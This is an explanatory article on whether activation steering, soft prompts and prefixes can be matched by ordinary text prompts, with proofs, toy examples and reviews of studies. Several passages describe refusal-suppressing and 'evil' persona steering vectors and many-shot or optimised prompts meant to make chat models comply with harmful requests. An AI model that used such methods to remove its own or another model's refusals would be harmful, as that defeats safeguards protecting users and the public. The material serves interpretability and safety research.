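# When an activation intervention is equivalent to a text prompt, and why it matters for control

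## What are steering, soft prompts and prefixes, and what counts as being equivalent to a text prompt?

Activation steering changes what a language model does by altering the numbers it computes as it runs. The model's weights and input text stay the same. Prompting, the more familiar method, puts written instructions or examples in the input. Soft prompts and prefixes fall between the two, using lists of numbers found by training in place of written words.

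All of these methods can make a fixed model take on a persona, drop its refusals or do better at a task. It is less clear whether the internal methods can do anything that a text prompt could not. Suppose a steering vector makes a chat model stop refusing dangerous requests. Anyone who can type to the model is a possible attacker if some text prompt does the same, but otherwise the danger comes only from people with access to the model's internals. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) criticizes researchers for often treating success with steering as evidence that prompts would succeed too. Whether that inference is sound depends on what "does the same" means, and it can mean at least four things.

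### From a prompt to a prediction

A tokenizer cuts a prompt such as "The capital of France is" into tokens, which are words and word fragments from the model's fixed vocabulary. We'll assume that each word here is one token. The model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a vector of numbers. In GPT-2-XL, which *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) uses for many of its experiments, each vector has 1,600 numbers. The table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so text can only put one of those rows at each position.

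Each embedding starts a running vector at its own position, and every layer of the model adds something to that vector. Researchers call it the residual stream. An activation is a vector that the model computes at one position and one layer. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two additions:

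h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

new hᵢ = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the residual stream at position i, and the MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. This is a large part of why steering is so easy. An engineer who adds a vector at a middle layer is doing what each layer already does, and the later layers take the sum as their input regardless of where the vector came from.

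Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. From the activation at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, using three learned matrices. To get its output at position i, it compares the query there with the keys at position i and all earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and averages the values:

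output at i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

and d is the length of a query. In the example, some head at the position of "is" might put most of its weight on "France", and so carry information about France to the end of the prompt.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final residual stream by an unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function (exponentiate each score, then divide by the total) turns these scores into probabilities, and "Paris" should be much more probable than any other token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Always picking the most likely token is called greedy decoding.

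Later tokens never change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the model stores them in a key-value cache and reuses them. Once the model has moved past a prompt, the prompt's tokens can affect later positions only through this cache, so anything that put the same keys and values there would have the same effect. Much of the comparison between text and internal interventions therefore depends on which caches text can produce.

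### Where each intervention enters

A text prompt changes which embeddings enter the model's first layer, and the frozen weights compute all the activations that follow. The number of possible text prompts up to any fixed length is finite, though extremely large.

A soft prompt is a sequence of input vectors that need not match the embedding of any real token. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put such vectors in front of the embedded input and trained only those vectors to raise the probability of the right answers. For their largest model, with 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt five positions long had 20,480 numbers, or 4,096 per position. The model processes these vectors exactly as it would process the embeddings of words, from the first layer on.

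A prefix goes further than a soft prompt and supplies vectors at every layer. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, reserved m extra positions before the input and trained the activations there directly. At every other position, the model computes activations as usual from the current token and everything to its left. At each layer, the prefix adds m learned keys and m learned values to the cache from the text. These take up as much memory as the cache of an m-token text prompt, as *Cartridges* (2025) notes of its own version of the method. Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonCACHE*, observe that the caches of text prompts and soft prompts are both possible prefixes, so text prompts are a special case of soft prompts, which are a special case of prefixes.

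Steering leaves the sequence of positions alone and modifies activations that are already there. In its additive form the formula is

h′ = h + c·s

where h is the activation at some layer and position, s is the steering vector and c sets the strength. Other versions remove a direction from the activation or rotate the activation towards it, but most of the work compared with prompting uses addition.

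The formula doesn't specify where to add the vector, and practice varies. Turner and colleagues add theirs at the start of the user's prompt, at a single layer. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, add theirs at every position after the user's prompt. Mishra and colleagues define steering as acting on every position in the context. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steer only over a short span that begins at the last prompt token. Prompt-position steering is steering confined to the prompt's positions or to a short span from its last token. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, add vectors once, after the model has processed the prompt, to the stored keys and values at one position. Placement matters for any comparison with text because a prompt acts only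 from its place in the context, whereas steering at every position continues to change the activations for as long as the model writes.

### Building a steering vector

The commonest recipe is the difference of means. Collect one set of prompts, D₊, that shows the wanted behaviour, and another, D₋, that does not. Record the activation for each prompt at the same layer and position, and subtract the averages:

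s = (1/|D₊|) Σ h(x) over x in D₊ − (1/|D₋|) Σ h(y) over y in D₋

Panickssery and colleagues built their prompt pairs from multiple-choice questions. The two prompts in a pair differed only in the answer letter at the end, so subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's removed most of what was unrelated to the behaviour. Turner and colleagues used only a single pair, such as "Love" and "Hate".

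For example, suppose a model has two-dimensional activations. The two prompts in D₊ give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average to (4, 2), and the two in D₋ give (1, 2) and (1, 0), which average to (1, 1). The steering vector is then s = (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1). If a new prompt gives the activation (1, 2) without steering, steering with c = 1 moves it to (4, 3), and steering with c = 2 moves it to (7, 4).

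Now suppose that this is the last layer, and that the vocabulary has only two tokens, "yes" and "no", whose logits are the first and second coordinates. Without steering, the model gives "yes" a probability of 27%. This rises to 73% with c = 1 and 95% with c = 2. Steering is usually applied at a middle layer in practice, so later layers transform the shift and the output changes much less regularly with c. But c can still be varied continuously, and text has no exact counterpart to this because a token is either in the prompt or not.

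The same subtraction works on prompts. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) takes a response that the model wrote under a steering prompt, runs it through the model again with the original prompt, and treats the difference in activations at each response token as the steering prompt's intervention. Every text prompt therefore corresponds to some change in activations, though the change varies from token to token, whereas plain steering adds the same vector each time. It is easy to compute the change from a prompt this way, but hard to find a text prompt that produces a given change.

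### Four senses of "equivalent"

The strictest kind of equivalence is state equivalence, in which a text prompt gives exactly the same activations as the intervention. If a prompt reproduced the steered activations at every layer and position that later tokens use, everything after that point would be the same too. An activation, output or behaviour is reachable if at least one text prompt within a stated length produces it to within a stated tolerance. Mishra and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, almost surely no text prompt exactly reproduces the steered activations.

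An attention-output match is far more local, requiring only that a text prompt and an intervention give the same output from one attention head at one position. For example, a head might give the last input token a weight of 1 before normalising, with a value of 2, and the rest of the text a weight of 2, with a value of 0. Appending a prompt token with weight 1 and value 6 makes the head output (1×2 + 2×0 + 1×6)/4 = 2. Steering can produce the same output without the extra token by altering the last input token so that it has weight 2 and value 4, because (2×4 + 2×0)/4 is also 2.

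The same steering vector can fail at other positions, which have different queries. If a later query gives the prompt token a weight of 9 and leaves the other weights unchanged, the prompted output is 56/12, or about 4.7. The steered output cannot exceed 4, whatever weight the altered token gets, because it is a weighted average of 4 and 0. Zhu and Zhu proved more generally that if some direction changes the key's dot product with the current query without changing the value, a suitable steering vector exists for any single hidden state. They guarantee that the same vector also works for a family of other hidden states, but outside that family they can only bound the error. Their proof covers one layer with the surrounding activations held fixed, and they do not claim equivalence for a whole model.

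A text prompt is functionally equivalent to an intervention if it gives the same output probabilities for every input in a stated set, even if the model's internal activations differ. Behavioural equivalence is weaker still, requiring only that the prompt and the intervention score alike on some stated measure, such as how often the model refuses. The model can refuse equally often under both and still write quite different sentences.

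These senses of equivalence are only loosely related, as we can see in the two-dimensional model by comparing the steered activation (4, 3) with three others that text prompts might have produced.

| Activation | Distance from the steered one | Probability of "yes" | Most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3), steered | 0 | 73% | yes |
| (5, 4) | 1.41 | 73% | yes |
| (6, 2) | 2.24 | 98% | yes |
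| (3.4, 3.6) | 0.85 | 45% | no |

No prompt in the table achieves state equivalence. The prompt that gives (5, 4) matches the output probabilities exactly, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits. The prompt that gives (6, 2) has different probabilities but the same most likely token, so greedy decoding would output the same word. The prompt whose activation is closest to the steered one is the only one that gives a different most likely token. The exact match at (5, 4) is partly due to the tiny vocabulary. Real models have many more tokens than dimensions, so two different final activations will usually give at least slightly different probabilities, though they can still share the most likely token.

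Something similar happens in a real model. Mishra and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, so that it answered harmful requests. They then tried to get the same result by filling the context with examples of harmful questions and compliant answers. With 32 or 64 examples the model often complied, so the prompts had some success by a crude behavioural standard. But they failed by the state standard, because the activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew.

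Bigelow and colleagues argued in 2025 that steering and examples in the prompt both shift a model's belief in the same hidden concept. Mishra and colleagues replied that the two are not mechanistically equivalent, because steering produces internal states that no prompt produces. Both can be right, because a theory of how beliefs shift can predict behaviour well even if steering and prompting never produce the same activations.

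### Which inputs, and how close

Any claim of equivalence also needs a scope. It could mean that for every input x, some added text p gives the same result as the intervention, where p can differ between inputs. Or it could mean that one p, chosen in advance, gives the same result for every x in the set, which is a much stronger claim. On a single question, a prompt could often match a steered answer by dictating it word for word, but that wouldn't count as reproducing what the vector does. Steering vectors are interesting largely because one vector works across many inputs, so the fair comparison is with a single prompt that does too.

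Whether a steering vector looks equivalent to a text prompt can depend on the inputs used to compare them. In a small experiment, Turner and colleagues tested whether adding their "weddings" vector was equivalent to inserting the word "weddings" into the text. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text, and divided it by the unmodified model's perplexity. On sentences about weddings, the ratios were similar, at 0.875 for the vector and 0.890 for the inserted word. On unrelated sentences, the vector barely changed prediction, at 0.994, while the inserted word made it worse, at 1.132. However, the experiment rules out equivalence with only one, clumsy prompt. A full sentence asking the model to bring up weddings where they fit might have worsened prediction less on unrelated sentences.

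Prompts up to any fixed length produce only finitely many activations in a continuous space, so an arbitrary vector is very unlikely to match one exactly. A proof that no prompt gives exactly the steered activation therefore leaves open whether some prompt comes close enough for the difference not to matter. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Studying them would also require a measure of closeness. Euclidean distance is the natural one for activations, but the table shows that it can be a very poor guide to how much the output differs.

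The usual measure of the difference between two probability distributions P and Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)) over all tokens t, which is zero only when they are identical. With the steered activation's distribution as P, the divergence is zero for (5, 4) and about 0.51 for (6, 2). *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) uses this measure to train prefixes that replace long documents, adjusting each prefix to bring the model's predictions as close as possible to those it makes with the document in its context. The prefix is 10 to 100 times shorter than the document, so its cache cannot copy the document's. The training aims for approximate functional equivalence on the questions it covers.

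### Who can use which intervention

An ordinary customer of a hosted model has black-box access, which means they can only send text and read replies. They can use text prompts but not soft prompts, because the service accepts tokens and looks up the embeddings itself. Turner and colleagues noted in 2023 that the APIs of the time generally did not let outsiders read or change activations either.

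The company that runs the model can use every method described here because it has white-box access, meaning it can read and change the model's internals. So can anyone who downloads an open-weights model and runs it on their own machine. A business that builds an app on someone else's hosted model can usually only supply text, even if it writes the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message).

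White-box methods also differ in what they require. Training a soft prompt or a prefix requires gradients, which are calculated by working backwards through the model and show how each number should change. A difference-of-means vector needs only ordinary forward runs and a way to record activations, and Panickssery and colleagues could make one in under five minutes on a single graphics processor. Using a finished vector takes even less, so a developer could make one privately and offer customers a slider for its strength without letting them see or change anything else inside the model.

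## Does any text prompt produce exactly the internal state that steering produces?

In an idealised model that computes with unlimited precision, ordinary steering almost certainly produces activations that no text prompt can reproduce exactly. Mishra and colleagues proved this for state equivalence, the strictest of the four senses, by adapting an earlier proof about ordinary prompts.

### Different prompts give different activations

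Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation. In other words, the map from prompts to activations is almost always injective, meaning that no two inputs share an output. This may be surprising, because some of a language model's operations can lose information. Attention averages many values into one vector, and many different sets of values have the same average. Layer normalisation, which rescales vectors, turns a vector and its double into nearly the same output.

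The theorem is about r(s; θ), the last token's activation after the final layer, where s is the prompt and θ stands for all the model's weights. The model uses this activation to predict the next token. The theorem assumes that the weights begin as a random draw from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and then go through any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, with probability one, r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ) for every pair of different prompts s and s′ that fit in the context window.

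The proof uses a property of real-analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are the smooth activation functions in most current models. If a real-analytic function of one variable is zero on any interval, however short, it is zero everywhere. The function max(0, x), which some older networks use, is not real-analytic, because it is zero for all negative x and positive for all positive x. With many variables, a real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which takes up no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper takes up no area. A random point therefore has probability zero of lying on that set.

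Now fix two prompts and define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

This is zero exactly when the two prompts collide, and it is real-analytic in the weights. To prove that collisions have probability zero, we therefore only need to find one setting of the weights at which the two prompts give different activations. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. If the prompts differ in their last token, the construction switches off every layer and gives the two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts differ earlier, it uses one attention head that puts almost all its weight on the first position where they differ and copies the information there to the last position. Only finitely many pairs of prompts fit in the context window, and a finite union of measure-zero sets has measure zero, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

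Training by gradient descent doesn't undo this, because it can't move a whole region of starting weights onto the zero-volume set where different prompts produce the same internal state. Each step is locally invertible at almost every point, so it can stretch or bend a region but not flatten it to zero volume. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to every layer and to other smooth optimisers such as Adam. The proof doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision updates, which are common in practice.

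Someone can deliberately build a model with collisions by giving two vocabulary items identical embeddings, so that swapping one for the other changes nothing. Nikolaou and colleagues looked for accidental collisions by comparing the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs in all, and found none in any model they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two prompts were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They also took the ten prompts with the closest activations and tried every vocabulary token as a continuation of each. This gave over 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision.

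### Recovering a prompt token by token

If every prompt has its own activations, we should be able to recover the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT. It requires the activations at every position of one layer, and it works because each activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it.

Suppose the vocabulary is "a", "b" and "c", and the hidden prompt is "a b". The first activation depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" in turn and finds that only "a" gives the observed activation. It keeps "a", tries "a a", "a b" and "a c", and finds that only "a b" matches at the second position. Recovering a prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens takes at most T × V tries, and usually far fewer, because SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each,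 SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took about 3,890 seconds.

SIPIT also finds the right token from noisy activations, as long as the error in each activation is less than half the smallest gap between the activations of any two candidate tokens.

This makes SIPIT a useful test of whether a prompt can produce a given set of activations. It either finds such a prompt or reaches a position where no token in the vocabulary matches the activations.

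### The theorems about steering

Injectivity means that no two prompts produce the same activation, but it doesn't establish whether any prompt produces a particular steered activation. However, the activations that prompts produce are isolated points, and Mishra and colleagues call everything between them a "hole". Steering moves an activation away from one of these points, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the result landed exactly on another.

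To make this precise, they define steering as adding the same vector at every position in the context. If the vector enters at a single layer, the steered activation there is just the natural activation plus the vector, because the layers below are unaffected. Let rᵢ be the natural activation at position i of the steered prompt and r′ₖ the activation at position k of some candidate prompt. Taking the strength to be 1, the function to study is

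g = ‖r′ₖ − (rᵢ + v)‖²

which is zero exactly when the steered activation equals the candidate's.

For a random v, the proof uses the fact that g is real-analytic in the weights and v together. When v = 0, g reduces to h, the function that compares two unsteered prompts, and h is not zero everywhere. So g isn't zero everywhere either, and a random model with a random vector has probability zero of producing a match.

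Real steering vectors aren't random, though. A difference-of-means vector is computed from the model's own activations, so it changes with the weights, and this dependence could make matches between steered and natural activations common. Mishra and colleagues address this by treating v as a function of the weights. Because v is a sum of activations with fixed coefficients, it is also real-analytic, so they again need only one setting of the weights at which the steered and natural activations differ.

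For example, imagine a model with a single weight θ, where prompt A has activation θ, prompt B has activation θ², and the steering vector is θ³. Steering A gives B's activation when θ + θ³ = θ². The proof only requires that the two sides differ for some θ, and at θ = 1 the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. The equation's only real solution is θ = 0, and a weight drawn from a bell curve has probability zero of being exactly 0.

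In a full-sized model, the construction depends on how the two prompts differ. When i and k are different positions, Mishra and colleagues choose weights that make each activation encode only its position. When the positions are the same but the tokens differ, they choose weights that make each activation encode only its token. When the positions and tokens are both the same, they use an attention head to carry forward a difference from earlier in the prompts.

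The theorem for difference-of-means vectors also assumes that each set of contrast prompts has at least two prompts, that their lengths vary, and that no position has the same token in every prompt in a set. Some assumptions like these are needed because adding Turner and colleagues' "Love" minus "Hate" vector at full strength to the "Hate" activation gives exactly the "Love" activation, so a text prompt produces this steered state at that position and layer.

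The assumptions in Mishra and colleagues' theorem, as written, don't cover chat prompts, although the researchers write that they hold for all practical contrast sets. Chat models wrap each user message in a template, so every contrast prompt begins and ends with the same special tokens. The theorem is very likely still true for these prompts. When all the prompts in both sets end in the same token, its embedding cancels in the subtraction, and the construction for different tokens still works. The construction for identical tokens is less explicit, and the researchers leave out the last step of its proof as easy to see.

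The remaining theorem is about an adversary who chooses the steering vector v to force a match. The adversary can always do this at one position by setting v equal to the gap between the two activations. But steering adds the same v at the next position, where the gap is almost surely different. If the gaps are (3, 1) and then (−2, 4), the vector (3, 1) closes only the first. The theorem depends on using one fixed vector throughout. An intervention with a separate vector for every position and layer could copy a prompt's effect exactly, since that effect is a change in activations that varies from token to token.

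### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three chat models with about a billion parameters or fewer, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used two vectors, with ten test prompts for each. They subtracted the first, a refusal vector, at a strength of 1 to stop the model refusing, and tested this on requests that a chat model should decline. The second vector gives the model an "evil" persona. They used it at a strength of 2 in Qwen and 1 in the other models, where a strength of 2 produced garbage.

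SIPIT recovered the original prompts from the natural activations in all three models. When given the steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt. The first activation depends only on the first token, and SIPIT tries the whole vocabulary, so no prompt of any length produces the steered activation at that position. But SIPIT compares candidates with the original only at the same positions, so it can't rule out a longer prompt whose later activations match the steered ones.

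Mishra and colleagues then took the nearest token at each position, even though none matched. This usually recovered the original prompt exactly, and otherwise got a few tokens wrong. The model gave ordinary, unsteered responses to the reconstructed prompts. Raising the steering strength didn't make the activations match other tokens either. They found this surprising and took it as a sign that steering shifts activations in unnatural ways.

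The nearest-token result has a simpler geometric explanation. Suppose the original token's activation is at (0, 0), another token's is at (10, 0), and steering adds (0, 30). The steered point is 30 from the original and about 31.6 from the other token, so the original is still the nearest, even though steering moved the activation three times the distance between the two tokens. In a space with a thousand or more dimensions, a steering vector can easily be nearly perpendicular to most of the differences between tokens. So the result shows that steering doesn't push activations towards other tokens, but not whether the steered activations are strange in any way that matters.

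The search with examples in the prompt didn't require the candidate to have the same length. The researchers used 1 to 64 examples, each pairing a harmful request with a steered response. They compared the natural activations on the test request and its steered response with the steered activations on the same tokens. In Llama, the distance grew with the number of examples, so the closest match came with no examples. The distances in Qwen and Gemma didn't fall either, though they rose only slightly and the models' compliance rates followed different patterns.

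Raw distance is a crude measure for this purpose. A long run of examples changes the topic, the format and the position of everything after it, and these changes all add to the distance. So the examples could have moved the activations partly in the direction of steering even though the total distance grew. Measuring movement along the steering vector separately would have shown whether this happened.

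They repeated the SIPIT and example searches on a version of Llama with 4-bit integer quantization, which stores numbers much more coarsely, and got similar results. They also made some brief trials of other methods:

- GEPA, a method that rewrites a prompt repeatedly to improve its results, typically produced prompts that spelled out part of the steered response and asked for more like it. In the example they print, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still refused.
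- Copying worked better as far as the text was concerned. When the prompt contained the steered response and an instruction to repeat it, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct did so word for word, but the activations at those words still differed from the steered ones.
- Prefix-tuning with 1 to 15 learned positions didn't reproduce the steered responses, and neither did the nearest real tokens.

The theorems don't cover learned prefixes, whose failure probably comes from the search used to find them. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained single input vectors from which Llama-3.2-1B could reconstruct passages of up to 512 tokens, so a few learned positions should have more than enough capacity for one response.

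### Exact unreachability and importance

The proofs don't depend on the size of the steering vector, so a steered activation can be exactly unreachable by any prompt even if steering makes no difference to the model's behavior. For example, if a random vector is a billionth as long as the activation it changes, the theorem for random vectors still implies that almost surely no prompt gives the resulting activation. But the model would behave in practically the same way with or without the vector, and 16-bit arithmetic would usually round it away entirely.

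Larger perturbations can be harmless too. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) presents evidence that natural activations sit in separate basins, and argues that later layers pull a disturbed activation back into one of them. On this account, steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another. If that's right, asking whether any prompt reaches the same basin as steering would be more useful than asking whether one reaches the same point.

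There is separate evidence that effective steering can produce activations far from any that a prompt produces. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They gave the model ten examples with the answers shuffled, so that the task was unclear, and compared its activations with those for the correct examples. The difference is the natural change that a good prompt makes. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. They had little effect when scaled down to the natural size. Copying in the correct prompt's activation at the steered layer alone had less than 2% of the effect of copying it at that layer and all later ones.

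So in these cases steering didn't work by recreating the state that a good prompt produces. This result is much more informative than the fact that the two states aren't exactly equal. But Shih and colleagues tested only one task in each model and chose settings where steering had a strong effect, so the ratios may be smaller elsewhere.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering in a straight line, by adding a vector, with steering along the curved surface on which natural activations lie. Steering along the surface moved the model's output smoothly from one concept to the next. Steering in a straight line made probability jump between concepts that weren't neighbours, and sometimes put more of it on unrelated tokens than on any of the concepts. A typical point on the curved surface is still not exactly the activation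 of any prompt, so testing whether a prompt can produce exactly the steered activation would not distinguish the two methods.

### From states to behaviour

The theorems concern activations, but Mishra and colleagues sometimes describe them as results about behaviour. In the abstract they submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, they ask whether text can realise "steered activation states". In a later version, they ask this about "steered behavior" and state in a figure caption that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour, a claim that doesn't follow from the proofs.

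A similar proof might well show that no prompt gives exactly the same output probabilities, since different final activations usually give different probabilities. But a user sees only the tokens. In the earlier model with two tokens, "yes" is the most likely token wherever its logit is larger, which is half the plane. Unlike a curve, that half has area, so the measure-zero argument doesn't rule out prompts whose activations fall in it. Nor does it rule out prompts that produce the same longer reply under greedy decoding, because many different activations lead to the same text.

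In the copying trial, different activations produced identical text. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that large families of different steering vectors, added at the same layer, lead to indistinguishable behaviour. If behaviour doesn't determine the steering vector, it doesn't determine the exact activation either, so a prompt could match the behaviour without matching the state.

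### What finite precision changes

Real computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so there are only finitely many possible activations. Kuratov and colleagues worked out what this means for a model with 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of 128,256, which are the figures for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. At 16 bits per number, one activation has

2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits

so there are at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸ different vectors at one position. One token carries log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits, and 32,768 / 16.97 ≈ 1,931. Prompts of 1,932 tokens outnumber the possible vectors by about 45,000 to one, so some of them must share a vector at their last position. The true threshold is slightly lower, because some 16-bit patterns stand for infinity or for no number at all. In the common bfloat16 format, leaving these out brings it down by one token.

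Llama accepts prompts much longer than this, so injectivity can't hold at a single position for every prompt that fits in its context window. The theorem therefore holds for the idealised model but not for the program that actually runs. But we can't tell from the counting argument which prompts collide, and nearly all prompts of that length are gibberish. Von Strauss looked for collisions among prompts drawn from 100,000 ordinary texts and found none at 16 bits, nor after rounding the activations to 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they had rounded the weights, not the activations.

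These collisions don't necessarily make steered states easier to reach, because some prompts can share a vector even if no prompt produces many of the others. If long prompts were spread evenly over all the possible vectors, nearly every vector would be produced by at least one prompt. But a trained model's activations are highly structured, and there is no reason to expect them to be spread evenly.

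For shorter prompts, counting supports Mishra and colleagues. There are about 2¹⁶⁹⁷ prompts of 100 tokens, so they can reach only a minuscule share of the 2³²⁷⁶⁸ vectors. Matching several positions is harder, because each position adds 32,768 bits to match and each token supplies only about 17. If a steered prompt has 20 positions, text prompts must be about 38,600 tokens long before they outnumber the possible states at even one layer.

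Finite precision weakens the guarantee. On a finite grid, every point can have some probability, so an argument about sets of measure zero no longer applies. An exact match with a short prompt is still extremely unlikely, but for very long prompts, neither the theorem nor the counting argument shows whether an exact match exists. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover quantization.

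Any practical test of equality also needs some tolerance, because a prompt may not exactly reproduce even its own activations from a minute earlier. Willison (2025), a software developer, summarises work by the company Thinking Machines on why models give varying answers to the same prompt. The main cause is that servers process requests in batches, whose size varies with how busy the servers are and slightly changes the results of the arithmetic. Mishra and colleagues met this problem when they ran SIPIT in batches, so they counted a token as a match if its distance was about ten times smaller than that of the next-best token.

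### How close text can come

In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar (2026) studies the near matches that Mishra and colleagues left to future work. Akar first recorded the activations that a steering vector would produce at a few fixed positions between the user's message and the model's reply. Akar then searched for a string of real tokens to add to the prompt that would bring the model's own activations as close as possible to these targets, measured by squared distance at four layers. The models had about 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

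The results depended on the behaviour. For a vector that makes the model answer in German, the added text reproduced the effect almost perfectly. A single string trained on many prompts also worked well on new prompts and other models, so it met the harder requirement that one text work for many inputs.

The match was weaker for a vector that suppresses refusal. The added text usually removed stock refusal phrases, but far fewer replies counted as successes under a stricter classifier that tests whether the reply complies with the request. Akar also used that classifier to re-evaluate the outputs of an earlier method of this kind, and found much lower success rates than its creators had reported. How closely text seems to match steering can therefore depend a great deal on how success is measured.

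These results are consistent with the theorems, because the search was only for closeness at a few positions, and Akar judged success by behaviour. They add evidence that text can produce a state near enough to a steered one to have much the same effect, "up to a loss that depends on the concept being steered".

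## What can a soft prompt or prefix make a fixed model do?

A soft prompt or prefix can do things that no text prompt of the same length can, but it acts on the model in the same way as text, by giving later positions something extra to attend to. Every text prompt corresponds to some prefix, so if no prefix can do something, no text prompt can either. Most researchers studying this use the functional sense of equivalence and ask whether one soft prompt or prefix can give the right output for every input in a set, exactly or approximately.

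### What a prefix does to one attention head

Let aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) be the weight, before normalising, that a query gives to content token j. The content is everything except the prefix, meaning the user's input and the reply so far. If A is the sum of these weights, the head's output without a prefix is

t = (1/A) Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

A prefix with one position adds one key and one value, v₀. If the query gives this key the weight a₀, the new output is

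t′ = (a₀v₀ + Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ) / (a₀ + A) = αv₀ + (1 − α)t, where α = a₀ / (a₀ + A)

The new output is therefore a weighted average of the old output and the prefix's value, where α is the prefix's share of attention. The prefix multiplies every content token's share by 1 − α, so the ratio between any two of these shares doesn't change.

For example, suppose two content tokens have weights 2 and 1 and values 1 and 4. The head outputs (2×1 + 1×4)/3 = 2. Adding a prefix with weight 1 and value 10 changes this to (2×1 + 1×4 + 1×10)/4 = 4. The prefix gets a quarter of the attention, so the new output is a weighted average of the prefix's value and the old output, ¼×10 + ¾×2 = 4. The content tokens' shares fall from 2/3 and 1/3 to 1/2 and 1/4, but their ratio is still two to one.

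Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, used this formula to compare prefix-tuning with full fine-tuning, which trains all of the model's weights. Fine-tuning can change the matrices that produce queries and keys, so it could make the head attend mostly to the second token. A prefix can't, because it only reduces the attention to both tokens by the same factor. Petrov and colleagues also checked this on the language model LLaMA, where a prefix at the first layer left the relative attention over the content unchanged.

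The formula allows a prefix to change a single output to any number. In the example, changing the prefix's value from 10 to −10 makes the head output −1, and we could get any other number by choosing a different value. The formula restricts the outputs only when the same prefix has to work for several inputs.

Suppose two inputs end in the same token, so that the head has the same query for both, and that their content weights have the same sum. The head outputs (0, 0) for the first input and (0, 1) for the second. We want a prefix that moves the first output to (1, 0) and leaves the second where it is. A prefix with share α and value (a, b) gives the outputs

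(αa, αb) and (αa, αb + 1 − α)

The first coordinates are always equal, so they can't be 1 and 0. A longer prefix doesn't help either, because for any given query its positions act like a single position with their combined weight and average value.

A prefix can't move both outputs by exactly the same amount, as adding a steering vector to the head's output would, because it shrinks the gap between them from 1 to 1 − α. But if nothing limits the size of the prefix's vectors, it can get as close as we like by combining a tiny share α with a huge value. With α = 1/1000 and a value of (1000, 0), the outputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.999).

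Longer prefixes do help when the inputs have different queries, because each query can divide its attention among the prefix positions differently. But Petrov and colleagues found that with trained prefixes, this division was nearly the same whatever the input. They suggest that this is because each learned vector has to both attract attention through its key and supply a useful value.

### Effects on later layers

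The ratios between the attention weights on content tokens stay fixed only within a layer. A prefix changes the content tokens' activations, and the next layer computes its queries and keys from them, so the prefix can affect where that layer attends.

Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. Let μ be the prefix's value in the first layer, tᵢ the first layer's usual output at position i, αᵢ the prefix's share of attention there, and H the product of the second layer's query and key matrices. Up to a constant factor, the second layer's score for position i attending to position j is

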